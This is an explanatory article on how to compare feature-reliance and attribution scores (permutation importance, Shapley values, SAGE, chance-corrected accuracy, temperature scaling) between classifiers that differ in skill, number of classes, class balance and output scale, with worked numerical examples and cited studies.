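# Comparing feature reliance across AI classifiers of different sizes and class balances

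## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a feature, and why are raw scores not comparable?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a scan "cancer" or "no cancer", or a loan applicant "will repay" or "will default". The properties it can use to choose a class are its features. A feature may be a column in a table, a word, a visual cue such as texture, or a direction in a neural network's internal activations. Feature-importance methods score how much a classifier depends on a feature. People use these scores to look for artefacts in medical models, check credit models for bias and choose genes for further study.

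Raw reliance scores from two models are hard to compare because they can differ for reasons other than reliance. Suppose that shuffling patients' ages lowers the accuracy of one hospital's model by 0.10 and another's by 0.05. The first model may depend twice as heavily on age, but it may also be more accurate to begin with and so have more accuracy to lose, or the disease may be more common among its test patients.

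### What counts as reliance

A classifier relies on a feature to the extent that changing or removing the feature changes the classifier's output or performance.

A feature can predict the class in the data without the classifier using it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine X-rays pooled from a general hospital and a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images. The centre sees more cancer, so the timestamp predicts cancer. A network trained on these images may use the timestamp or may rely only on the medical signs, and we can't tell which from the data. To be sure which features a model used, Zhou and colleagues had to alter the data. They reassigned labels at random, so that the original image no longer determined the class, and then added a mark tied to the new labels. Any model that beats the best accuracy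 possible without the mark must be using it.

A classifier also does not always rely most on its best predictor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers on synthetic data with two features. The "core" feature pointed to the right class 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature did so only 85% of the time, but it was scaled up to 64 times the strength of the core feature in the input, which made it easier to extract. Nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and when the shortcut was easy enough to extract relative to the core feature, they could rely on it more than on the core feature.

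A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a probe (a small model that reads a property out of internal activations) to detect whether a word begins a phrase, using activations from the language model BERT. The probe was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when they erased that information, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. They suspect that earlier layers had already used it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, report a similar gap between the information present and the information used in an image model that counts objects.

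Finally, relying on a feature can mean following it when it conflicts with another. For example, an experimenter can give an image the outline of a boat and the surface texture of a chair, and see which label the classifier picks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a classifier may follow one feature because it is more salient, and may still depend heavily on the other in ordinary images.

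### Measuring the loss of performance

The most direct way to measure reliance is to disturb a feature and see how much worse the classifier does. Permutation importance measures the classifier's performance on a test set, shuffles the feature's values across the examples, and measures performance again. Shuffling preserves the feature's values and their proportions but removes their link with the class. The feature's importance is the difference between the two performance measurements.

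Consider a classifier small enough to work out by hand. It has one input, x. Among positive examples x follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and among negatives a normal distribution with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. Write p for the prevalence, which is the share of examples that belong to the positive class. The classifier's output is

log-odds = 2x + ln(p / (1 − p)).

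The log-odds of a class, also called the logit, are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds at x are 2x plus a term set by the prevalence, because the ratio of the two normal densities at x is e^(2x). No classifier whose only input is x can do better than this formula.

At p = 0.5 the prevalence term vanishes, and the classifier predicts "positive" whenever x is above zero. The probability that x is above zero for a positive example is 0.841, as is the probability that it is below zero for a negative one, so the accuracy is 0.841. Shuffling x lowers the accuracy to 0.500. Another measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The difference in x between a random positive and a random negative has mean 2 and standard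 deviation √2, which gives an AUC of 0.921. Shuffling x lowers this to 0.500 too. The importance of x in the same classifier is therefore 0.341 when measured by accuracy and 0.421 when measured by AUC.

Measuring reliance as a ratio gives yet another value. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines "model reliance" as the expected loss with the feature scrambled, divided by the expected loss without scrambling. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means the loss doubles. If the loss is the error rate, scrambling raises the example classifier's loss from 0.159 to 0.500, a model reliance of 3.15. The paper also allows the difference between the two losses as an alternative definition.

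Shuffling works for features that are columns in a table, but a visual cue such as texture has no column to shuffle. Burgert and colleagues instead suppress the cue by transforming the image, for instance by blurring it, and measure how much accuracy remains.

Another common procedure is to delete the feature, train a new model and compare its accuracy with the original's. Fisher and colleagues point out that this involves two models and so does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance", and it can differ greatly from the original model's reliance. Suppose two columns carry the same information and the original model depends completely on one of them. Deleting that column lets the retrained model use the other, so accuracy does not change.

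### Dividing a prediction among features

The other family of measures starts from a single prediction and assigns each feature a share of it, called an attribution. The most popular attributions are Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a payoff among cooperating players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the widely used SHAP method, which is based on Shapley values.

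The calculation needs reference data, which are examples that supply values for "absent" features. With every feature absent, the prediction is the classifier's average output on the reference data. We then reveal the actual example's features one at a time, filling in the features that are still hidden with values from the reference data. Each newly revealed feature gets credit for the change in the average output. Because that credit can depend on the order in which we reveal the features, we average it over every possible order.

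*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates the arithmetic with a toy model for a moving company. The model outputs 1 ("hire") for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. Of the applicants, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters. All the good lifters are men, so the average output is 0.5. For a man who is a good lifter, the model outputs 1, which is 0.5 above the average.

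- If his sex comes first, the average output stays at 0.5, since half the pool can lift. Sex gets 0. Revealing his lifting then raises the output to 1, so lifting gets 0.5.
- If his lifting comes first, the average rises to 0.9, since 90% of the pool are men. Lifting gets 0.4 and sex the remaining 0.1.

The means over the two orders are 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting. They add up to 0.5 because Shapley values always add up to the prediction (here 1) minus the average prediction on the reference data (here 0.5). The model treats its two inputs symmetrically, but lifting gets nine times the credit because good lifters are less common than men in the reference data.

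In Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. In the example classifier at p = 0.5, the weight is 2 and the average of x is 0, so the attribution is 2x on the log-odds scale. An example with x = 1.5 gets an attribution of 3. To get one number for a whole dataset, practitioners usually average the absolute values of the attributions, which gives 2.33 here.

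This calculation does not use the true classes. Suppose we apply the example classifier to new data in which x has the same spread as before but no relation to the class. Its accuracy is 0.500 with or without shuffling, so the permutation importance is zero, but the mean absolute attribution is still 2.33. Both numbers are correct, because the classifier's output still depends on x even though its accuracy does not. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) combines the two approaches by applying the Shapley calculation to predictive power instead of to a single output.

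Researchers disagree about how to fill in the absent features. The interventional option draws their values without regard to the revealed features, while the observational option draws only values that plausibly go with the revealed ones. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input. Its interventional Shapley values were zero, but its observational ones were not, because it correlates with inputs the model uses.

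Chen and colleagues think each option suits some uses. In simulated gene data, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the outcome, the observational values recovered more of the true genes. The interventional values did better for a loan model. Setting the features they ranked highest for an applicant to their averages lowered the predicted log-odds of default much more than doing the same with the observational ranking. If reliance means that changing a feature changes what the classifier does, the interventional values are the natural choice, and body mass index should get zero. But both interventional values and shuffling can produce combinations of feature values that no real case would have, and the score then partly reflects the classifier's behaviour on those inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between observational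 and interventional values a catch-22.

### What moves a raw score

At p = 0.5, the classifier in each row below gets all its information about the class from x, but the raw scores still differ widely.

| Version of the example classifier | Accuracy lost by shuffling | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.341 | 2.33 |
| Class means at 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.099 | 0.41 |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.341 | 4.67 |
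| Output given as a probability | 0.341 | 0.34 |
| x entered as two identical columns, one column scored | 0.131 | 1.17 |

When the class means are closer together, even the best classifier reaches an accuracy of only 0.599. Its accuracy can therefore fall by only 0.099 before it reaches chance, although the classifier depends on x as completely as before.

Doubling a classifier's log-odds changes neither its decisions nor the accuracy lost, but it doubles every attribution. Converting the output to a probability shrinks the average attribution to about a seventh. The mismatch can be far larger between models that predict different quantities. *SMACE* (2021) discusses a company with one model for the probability that a customer leaves and another for the customer's value in thousands of euros, and a feature used in both will nearly always look more important in the second.

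The number of inputs affects feature scores because inputs that carry the same information share the credit. If a column is replaced by two identical copies, each with half the original weight, the predictions stay exactly the same, but each copy gets half the original attribution. Shuffling one copy also does limited damage to the predictions because the other stays intact. Pooling features can have the opposite effect, and *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) warns that groups with more features often score higher.

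Raw scores also depend on which examples are in the test sample. With 100 test examples, an accuracy of 0.841 has a standard error of about 0.037, so measurements of the same classifier on two different samples can easily differ by several points. Random shuffling adds more variation, which is why Fisher and colleagues average over all pairs of examples instead of relying on one random permutation.

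Attributions also depend on the reference data. An example with x = 1 gets an attribution of 2 when the reference data contain both classes equally. It gets 4 when they contain only negatives, whose average x is −1, and 0 when they contain only positives. Merrick and Taly found a similar spread for a hiring model that uses only sex. A male applicant's sex gets an attribution of 0.10 when the reference is the applicant pool and 0.50 when all combinations of inputs count equally.

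Prevalence can reduce a feature's score to zero. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, note that when only 5% of cases belong to the smaller class, a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) may assign every case to the larger one. Its error rate is then 5%, and shuffling a feature's values will not change it.

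A popular way to avoid these problems is to compare ranks. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) takes the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature in three models, normalises these values within each model, ranks the features and uses the median of the three ranks. Ranks have no units, so a model with outputs in euros can be compared with one whose outputs are probabilities, but ranking discards the size of the differences between features. If one model divides its total attribution among three features as 50%, 49% and 1%, and another as 90%, 6% and 4%, the ranks are identical, even though the second feature is nearly as important as the first in one model and marginal in the other. Ranks also still depend on the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution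 methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

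## How can losses of performance be compared between classifiers that differ in skill or number of classes?

To compare the size of reliance and not only its rank, researchers have to adjust the scores for each classifier's skill. The common adjustments use the classifier's performance on unchanged ("clean") inputs and its performance after a feature is shuffled or suppressed. They combine these two measurements differently, and the choice of adjustment can reverse the conclusion about which classifier relies more on the feature.

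### Differences, ratios and retained accuracy

Suppose two models each choose between two equally common classes. Suppressing a feature raises model A's error rate from 0.10 to 0.20 and model B's from 0.01 to 0.05. A higher value means more reliance in the first two rows of the table and less reliance in the last two.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in loss | suppressed error − clean error | 0.10 | 0.04 |
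| Ratio of losses | suppressed error / clean error | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Retained accuracy | suppressed accuracy / clean accuracy | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | (suppressed accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance) | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Model B relies more on the feature according to the ratio of losses, but model A does according to the other three measures. Without the feature, A makes 10 more mistakes per 100 cases and B makes only 4 more, but this is a fivefold increase for B because it made so few mistakes with the feature. Retained accuracy is also a ratio, but it divides by correct answers, which outnumber errors in an accurate model, so the same change is proportionally smaller.

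This disagreement arises only between models. Within one model, the clean performance and the chance level are fixed, so all four measures rank the features in the same order. Fisher and colleagues used the ratio to compare features within a model they trained to imitate COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Shuffling race and sex together multiplied the model's loss by 1.09, while shuffling age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 2.78. The difference in loss would give the same order.

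Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio so that scores would be comparable across problems, whatever the scale of the outcome. Dong and Rudin (2020) show in *Variable Importance Clouds* that, for linear models scored by squared error, multiplying the outcome by t multiplies the difference in loss by t². If a company records a customer's value in euros instead of thousands of euros, every difference grows a millionfold, while the ratio stays the same. But error rates have no units, so this argument does not favour the ratio for comparing classifiers by error rate. Dong and Rudin define both the difference and the ratio and leave the choice to "the specific application".

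The ratio also has a ceiling that depends on the classifier's skill. If shuffling reduces a two-class model to guessing, its error rate becomes 0.50. The ratio is then 5 for a model with a clean error of 0.10 and 50 for a model with a clean error of 0.01. The ratio for the example classifier from the previous section likewise falls from 3.15 to 1.25 when the class means are closer together, although both versions get all their information from x.

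The ratio becomes unstable as the clean loss approaches zero. With 1,000 test examples, model B's clean error of 0.01 is 10 mistakes, with a standard error of about 3. Suppose it still makes 50 mistakes without the feature. If it had made 7 mistakes on clean inputs, the ratio would be 7.1, and with 13 it would be 3.8. The difference in loss would only move between 0.043 and 0.037. With no clean mistakes, the ratio has no finite value. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the difference are more stable when the clean loss is small.

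Finally, a ratio doesn't reflect the absolute level of performance. An increase in error rate from 0.01 to 0.02 and an increase from 0.20 to 0.40 both give a ratio of 2, but the first adds one mistake per 100 cases and the second adds 20.

### Correcting for chance

Retained accuracy is a popular measure for image classifiers, and Burgert and colleagues use it to compare networks with people. It is easy to interpret, but its lowest realistic value depends on the number of classes. A two-class model with a clean accuracy of 0.90 that is reduced to guessing at random still gets half its answers right, so it retains 56% of its accuracy. With 100 equally common classes, it would retain about 1%.

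The chance-corrected scale removes this floor by subtracting the chance level, which is the performance of a classifier that ignores its input, from both accuracies. A score of 1 means that suppression did no damage, and a score of 0 means that it reduced the classifier to guessing. Take a model whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70:

- Its retained accuracy is 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78, whatever the number of classes.
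- With two equally common classes, chance is 0.50 and the corrected score is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50.
- With a hundred equally common classes, chance is 0.01 and the corrected score is 0.69 / 0.89 = 0.775.

The two-class model has lost half its advantage over guessing, and the hundred-class model has lost less than a quarter. The correction for guessing is small when there are many classes. Burgert and colleagues used 16 classes in their comparison with people, so if clean accuracy were perfect, the correction would lower a retained accuracy of 0.28 to 0.23.

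Chance correction also solves the problem with the example classifier. The original version and the version with closer class means both score 0, because shuffling x reduces each to guessing. The other three measures give the two versions different scores.

The corrected score still depends on what the classes are. For example, a classifier that tells two dog breeds apart by coat colour alone would fall from an accuracy of 1.00 to 0.50 without colour, which is a corrected score of 0. A second classifier might have 100 classes, made up of 50 such pairs, and identify the pair from other features, using colour only to choose between its two members. Its accuracy would also fall from 1.00 to 0.50, but its corrected score would be 0.49. Both scores are reasonable, because the second classifier uses much more than colour. But they don't show that the two classifiers depend equally on colour when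 choosing between the two breeds in a pair.

For weak models, the correction is unstable because the denominator is close to zero. Suppose a two-class model has an accuracy of 0.52 on clean inputs and 0.51 after suppression, which gives a corrected score of 0.50. With 1,000 test examples, the clean accuracy has a standard error of about 0.016. With the suppressed accuracy unchanged, the score would be 0.28 if the clean accuracy were one standard error higher and 2.5 if it were one standard error lower. A sensible precaution is to leave out any model whose clean accuracy isn't clearly above chance.

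The correction also hides absolute performance. A two-class model that falls from 0.60 to 0.55 gets the same score as one that falls from 0.90 to 0.70, although only the second is still of much use. When classes are unequal in size, the chance level depends on the class shares and the performance measure, a further difficulty discussed later.

### Dividing up a classifier's predictive power

The denominator of the chance-corrected scale is the classifier's total advantage over ignoring its input. We can also divide this total among the features. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, by Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, does this with a method called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). The predictive power of a set of features is

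predictive power = loss of the average prediction − loss when the classifier has only those features.

SAGE uses the same Shapley calculation as in the moving-company example, but credits each feature with the fall in loss instead of the change in output. The values add up to the predictive power of the full feature set. A feature that makes predictions worse can get a negative value.

The usual loss for classifiers is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. At p = 0.5, the example classifier's average output is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693. With x available, the log loss is 0.356, so x has a SAGE value of 0.337. In the version with closer class means, the SAGE value of x is only 0.030.

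SAGE does not normalise its values, so they are in units of loss. The two natural ways to normalise them lead to different conclusions about the example classifier.

| SAGE value of x | Original | Class means at 0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 0.337 | 0.030 |
| Divided by the loss without features | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Divided by the classifier's total predictive power | 1.00 | 1.00 |

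Dividing by the log loss without features adjusts for how uncertain the class is before any features are used, which matters when the number of classes differs. With 100 equally common classes, this loss is 4.61, so undivided values can be almost seven times as large as with two. This division doesn't adjust for skill, so the weaker version still scores far lower. Dividing by total predictive power does adjust for skill, because it turns each value into a share of what the classifier achieves.

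Shares of predictive power can be compared between classifiers of unequal skill, but only as descriptions of how each classifier's skill is divided among its features. Suppose one classifier has a predictive power of 0.20, all from x, and another gets 0.20 from x and 0.20 from a second, unrelated feature. The share of x is 100% in the first and 50% in the second, although x contributes the same amount to both. The lower share therefore does not mean that the second classifier relies less on x. Shares also become meaningless when the total is small and some contributions are negative. If one feature contributes 0.05 and another −0.03, their shares are 250% and −150%.

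An experiment by Covert and colleagues illustrates when undivided values are the better choice. They took a classifier trained on bank marketing data and shifted the month by one in a test set, as a data-entry error might. The month's SAGE value fell well below its value on correct data, which identified the month as the source of the problem. Converting the values to shares would have raised the share of every feature whose value had not changed.

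The starting point can also distort comparisons, because it is the classifier's own average output. If half the cases are positive, predicting 0.5 for every case gives a log loss of 0.693, while predicting 0.3 gives 0.780. A classifier whose outputs are too low on average can therefore get an extra 0.087 of predictive power just because its starting point is worse. When comparing classifiers on the same data, it would be safer to give them all the same starting point, such as the best constant prediction.

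The treatment of missing features also matters here. SAGE's definition uses the observational option, so if a classifier uses only one of two identical columns, each gets half the credit. The practical algorithm uses the interventional option, so the unused column gets no credit. Covert and colleagues regard this as an approximation that future work should remove, but it is arguably an improvement for measuring reliance, as the body mass index example suggests.

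Covert and colleagues tested how well such scores describe groups of features. For each of five datasets, they drew several thousand subsets of features, trained a new model on each subset, and checked whether the summed scores of the included features correlated with the model's performance. For SAGE, the correlation was 0.99 on the bank marketing data but only 0.49 on images of handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Permutation importance did about as well as SAGE on all five datasets. Deleting one feature at a time and retraining did far worse on the digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because losing a single pixel makes almost no difference to a retrained model. So the shares of two features may not add up to what a model could achieve with those two alone, and SAGE's practical advantage over permutation importance was small in this test. *iSAGE*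 (2023), which adapts SAGE to streams of data, also notes that exact importance scores are often hard to interpret.

### What the best possible model would lose

All the measures so far describe a particular classifier. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, instead define importance as a property of the population. A feature's importance is the difference in predictive performance between the best possible predictor that uses all the features and the best possible predictor that excludes that feature.

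They allow several measures of performance, which divide by different things:

- R² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. Fisher and colleagues suggest the same division as a way to make differences in loss easier to interpret.
- The deviance measure is one minus the log loss divided by the log loss of a model that knows only the prevalence. Without x, the example classifier's best substitute is that model, so the importance of x is 0.49, as in the second row of the table above.
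- Accuracy and AUC have no divisor, so the importance is simply the number of points lost.

None of these divides by the best predictor's total skill. A feature will therefore tend to score lower in a population where the class is hard to predict than in one where the class is easy to predict, even if the feature supplies all the available information in both.

The choice of measure also affects how much more important one feature seems than another. Williamson and colleagues simulated a two-class problem with two informative features, whose coefficients were 2.5 and 3.5. Their importances are 0.136 and 0.236 when measured by accuracy, so the second feature is 1.7 times as important. They are 0.105 and 0.221 when measured by AUC, a factor of 2.1. Williamson and colleagues also used real data to study which features of HIV proteins predict whether an antibody can neutralise the virus. The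 leading groups of features were similar under different measures, but the sizes of the importances and their p-values differed greatly.

In practice nobody has the best possible predictor, so researchers estimate it by training flexible models with and without the feature. Williamson and colleagues show how to put confidence intervals on the resulting importance estimate. In their simulations, intervals based on random forests reached the intended 95% coverage only when the researchers tested each model on data it had not been trained on. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) builds on the same definition of importance.

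Population importance is useful for comparing populations, such as two hospitals with different patients. It can't show that one classifier relies on a feature more than another does, because two classifiers for the same population have the same population importance by definition. Like retraining, it can also assign zero importance to a feature on which a classifier depends completely, if another column carries the same information. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) develops a version that divides the importance between such columns. Calculating it exactly requires a model for every subset of features, over a million for 20 features, so the method fits models for a random sample of the subsets.

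Covert and colleagues show that when a classifier outputs the true class probabilities, the predictive power it gets from any set of features under log loss equals the most that any model could get from them. Its SAGE values then match the features' population importance, provided SAGE is computed as defined, with the observational option. If a feature has high population importance but a low SAGE value for an ordinary classifier, the classifier has probably failed to use available information.

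### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How many more mistakes will the classifier make without the feature? | Difference in error rate |
| By what factor will its mistakes increase? | Ratio of losses, if the clean loss is well above zero |
| What fraction of its accuracy will survive? | Retained accuracy, between models with the same chance level |
| What fraction of its advantage over guessing will survive? | Chance-corrected accuracy, if the advantage is clearly above zero |
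| How much does each feature add to its predictive power? | Undivided SAGE values, with the same loss and starting point |
| How is its predictive power made up? | SAGE values as shares of the total |
| How much would the best possible model lose? | Population importance |

The difference suits a hospital that wants to know how many patients a faulty scanner setting would put at risk. The chance-corrected scale is better for a researcher who wants to know whether a small and a large network depend on the same cue to a similar degree. Both would need a further check before using the scores to decide which features to drop. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that the properties that make Shapley values a fair way to divide credit don't guarantee a good choice of features.

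The first four measures need only the clean performance, the suppressed performance and the chance level. If researchers publish all three, readers can calculate any of these measures and see whether a ranking of models depends on which one they use.

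## How can attributions be compared between models whose outputs are on different scales?

Shapley attributions have the same units as the prediction they divide up, so two models that use the features in the same way can still get different attributions. This happens if one outputs log-odds and the other probabilities, or if both output log-odds but one makes more confident predictions.

Multiplying the example classifier's log-odds by four makes every log-odds attribution four times larger but doesn't change any decision made at a threshold of p = 0.5.

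| Score for x at p = 0.5 | Original | Log-odds multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by shuffling | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Mean absolute attribution, log-odds | 2.33 | 9.33 |
| Mean absolute attribution, probability | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| SAGE value, log loss | 0.337 | −0.023 |

The probability attributions grow by only about a third, because a probability can't exceed 1. SAGE divides up the loss instead of the output, and its value turns negative because the multiplied classifier is so confident when it is wrong. Its log loss is 0.716, slightly worse than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 0.5 for everyone.

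### Log-odds or probabilities

Probabilities compress effects near 0 and 1. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.731, but raising them from 4 to 5 only raises it from 0.982 to 0.993. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a medical triage note with two warning signs that carry much the same information. Removing one of them lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the sign looks almost irrelevant on the probability scale. The paper therefore computes Shapley values on the log-odds scale and notes that research on text classifiers has almost always used probabilities.

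Log-odds have the opposite weakness, because they magnify differences that rarely matter in practice. Raising a probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91. If a model outputs a probability of exactly 1, the log-odds are infinite and the researcher has to cap them. Capping the probability at 0.999 gives log-odds of 6.9, while capping it at 0.999999 gives 13.8, so the arbitrary choice of cap can double the attributions.

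The choice of scale can also change which features look most important. Suppose one feature moves borderline cases from log-odds of 0 to 1, and another moves equally many clear cases from 4 to 6. The second feature is twice as important in log-odds, but its effect on the probability is only about a fifteenth as large. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows such a reordering for a single model explained on both scales. The model's decisions give no reason to prefer either scale, since any threshold on the log-odds has an equivalent threshold on the probability, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out. Log-odds are better for studying how a classifier weighs evidence, and probabilities are better for measuring how much a feature changes people's predicted risk.

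Two sets of attributions can differ even when both are in log-odds. To compute a Shapley value, we average the model's output over the values of absent features, and we can average either the log-odds or the probabilities. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a case in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. Before comparing two models, researchers should check that the software averages on the same scale for both.

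### Four ways to correct for scale

Consider three classifiers with two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

- The base classifier has log-odds of x₁ + 0.5x₂, and its probabilities are accurate.
- The overconfident classifier has log-odds of 4x₁ + 2x₂. It makes the same decisions on the same data.
- The weak classifier has log-odds of 0.1x₁ + 0.05x₂. Its probabilities are also accurate, but it comes from a population in which the features barely predict the class.

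The table gives the attribution of x₁ for an example in which both features equal 1.

| Correction | Base | Overconfident | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.10 |
| Divide by the sum of absolute attributions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Divide by the standard deviation of the output | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Divide by the prediction minus its reference value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

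**Dividing by the sum of absolute attributions** turns each attribution into a share of the total. This removes any constant multiplier but also all information about total strength, so the weak classifier looks the same as the base classifier. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) reports shares of this kind for a tree-based classifier that predicts when language models can pass an expression from one to another without errors. Always predicting failure is right 87.8% of the time, and the paper acknowledges that its classifier is only modestly better. The shares would add up to 100% however small the improvement. They also tend to fall as a model gets more inputs, a problem discussed later.

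**Dividing by the standard deviation of the output** expresses each attribution relative to how much the classifier's output varies across a dataset. Unlike shares calculated separately for each example, this preserves the difference between examples with strong and weak evidence. But the result depends on the sample. If one hospital's patients vary half as much on both features as another's, the standard deviation is halved, and the same patient gets a normalized attribution twice as large from the same classifier. When the output hardly varies, dividing by a standard deviation close to zero makes small attributions large, which is how the weak classifier's attribution of 0.10 becomes 0.89.

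**Dividing by the prediction minus its reference value** gives the same result as shares when all the attributions have the same sign. Like shares of predictive power, it becomes unreliable when they cancel. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.8, the base classifier's attributions are 1.0 and −0.9, and the prediction is only 0.1 above its reference value. The corrected scores are 10 and −9. If x₂ falls to −2.2, the prediction drops to 0.1 below the reference value and the scores become −10 and 11. The score of x₁ changes sign even though x₁ and its attribution stay the same. Dividing by the sum of the absolute attributions avoids this and gives shares of about 53% and 47% at x₂ = −1.8, but those shares don't show that the two features nearly cancel.

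**Temperature scaling** divides all of a classifier's log-odds by one number, the temperature, which the researcher chooses to minimise the log loss on labelled examples held out of training. The overconfident classifier needs a temperature of 4, and the other two need 1 because their probabilities are already accurate. Log-odds attributions shrink by the same factor as the log-odds, but probability attributions have to be recomputed.

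This is the only one of the four corrections that removes the overconfidence and still shows that the weak classifier responds less to x₁. It doesn't equalize attributions between classifiers of unequal skill. The version of the example classifier with closer class means keeps its much smaller attributions because its probabilities are already accurate.

Temperature scaling needs labeled data, and the fitted temperature depends on which data is used. If x has no relation to the class in the held-out data and the classes are equally common, the best temperature for the example classifier is infinite, and all its attributions shrink to zero. A single temperature also can't correct a classifier that is overconfident for some groups and underconfident for others.

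For most comparisons, it would make sense to calibrate both models first, then report the total of the absolute attributions alongside each feature's share of that total. The total shows how strongly each classifier responds to its inputs, and the shares show how that response is divided among the features.

### Choosing the reference input

Some attribution methods compare each example with a single reference input instead of a set of reference data. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) group methods for neural networks by what they measure. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature. Other methods divide one of three quantities among the features: the output itself, its difference from the output for a chosen reference input, or its difference from the average output. In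 one of their simulations, a feature has a mean of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. Its average attribution is about 2 if the reference is zero and about 0 if the reference is the feature's mean. They argue that much of the reported disagreement between attribution methods comes from such differences in what the methods measure, not from differences in quality.

When each feature makes a separate contribution to the log-odds, changing the reference input shifts each feature's attributions by a constant, so the differences between examples stay the same. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a result of this kind for naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up one log-odds contribution per feature. The Shapley values differ from those contributions only by a fixed shift, so the distance between any two examples is the same whichever of the two is used. Comparing how two models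 distinguish between the same pair of examples is therefore safer than comparing average attributions, at least for models of this form.

An all-zero reference is popular but can be misleading. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, give the example of a feature with categories coded 0 to 3, where zero is an actual category rather than a missing value. Zero can also stand for different things in two models. If one model takes age in years and the other takes age standardised to a mean of zero, an all-zero reference represents a newborn in the first and a person of average age in the second.

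Haug and colleagues compared several references on five tabular datasets with four attribution methods. They replaced the features with the highest attributions with random noise and measured how far the classifier's performance fell, since a good attribution method should identify the features whose loss lowers performance most. No reference was best in every case, but averages over training data, constants, and blurred or slightly noisy versions of the example generally did well. Values drawn uniformly from each feature's range and the real example furthest from the one being explained often did no better than a random baseline.

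They also describe a "neutral" reference on the classifier's decision boundary, but did not test it. It has some appeal because the log-odds there are zero, so the attributions add up to the full log-odds. But two classifiers usually have different boundaries, so each would need its own reference input, and their attributions would measure changes from different starting points. It's better to use the same real examples as reference data for both models. The mix of classes in those examples also needs attention (see the section on Shapley attributions and class imbalance).

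### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes usually produces one raw score, or logit, per class and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. The logit for a single class therefore has no fixed zero point, and its attributions can include effects that do not influence the prediction.

The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a classifier chooses between cat, dog and car. Without information about fur, all three logits are 0. Seeing fur raises the logits for cat and dog to 3.

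| Output explained | Attribution of fur |
|---|---|
| Logit for cat | 3.00 |
| Cat minus dog | 0.00 |
| Cat minus car | 3.00 |
| Log-odds of cat against everything else | 0.64 |

Fur is strong evidence for a cat over a car but no evidence for a cat over a dog. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* combines such comparisons into one number, the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others. This is convenient, but the number depends on which other classes are available. The difference between the logits of two shared classes is a better target for comparing models with different sets of classes. It is also easy to calculate, because its Shapley values are the differences between the Shapley values for each logit.

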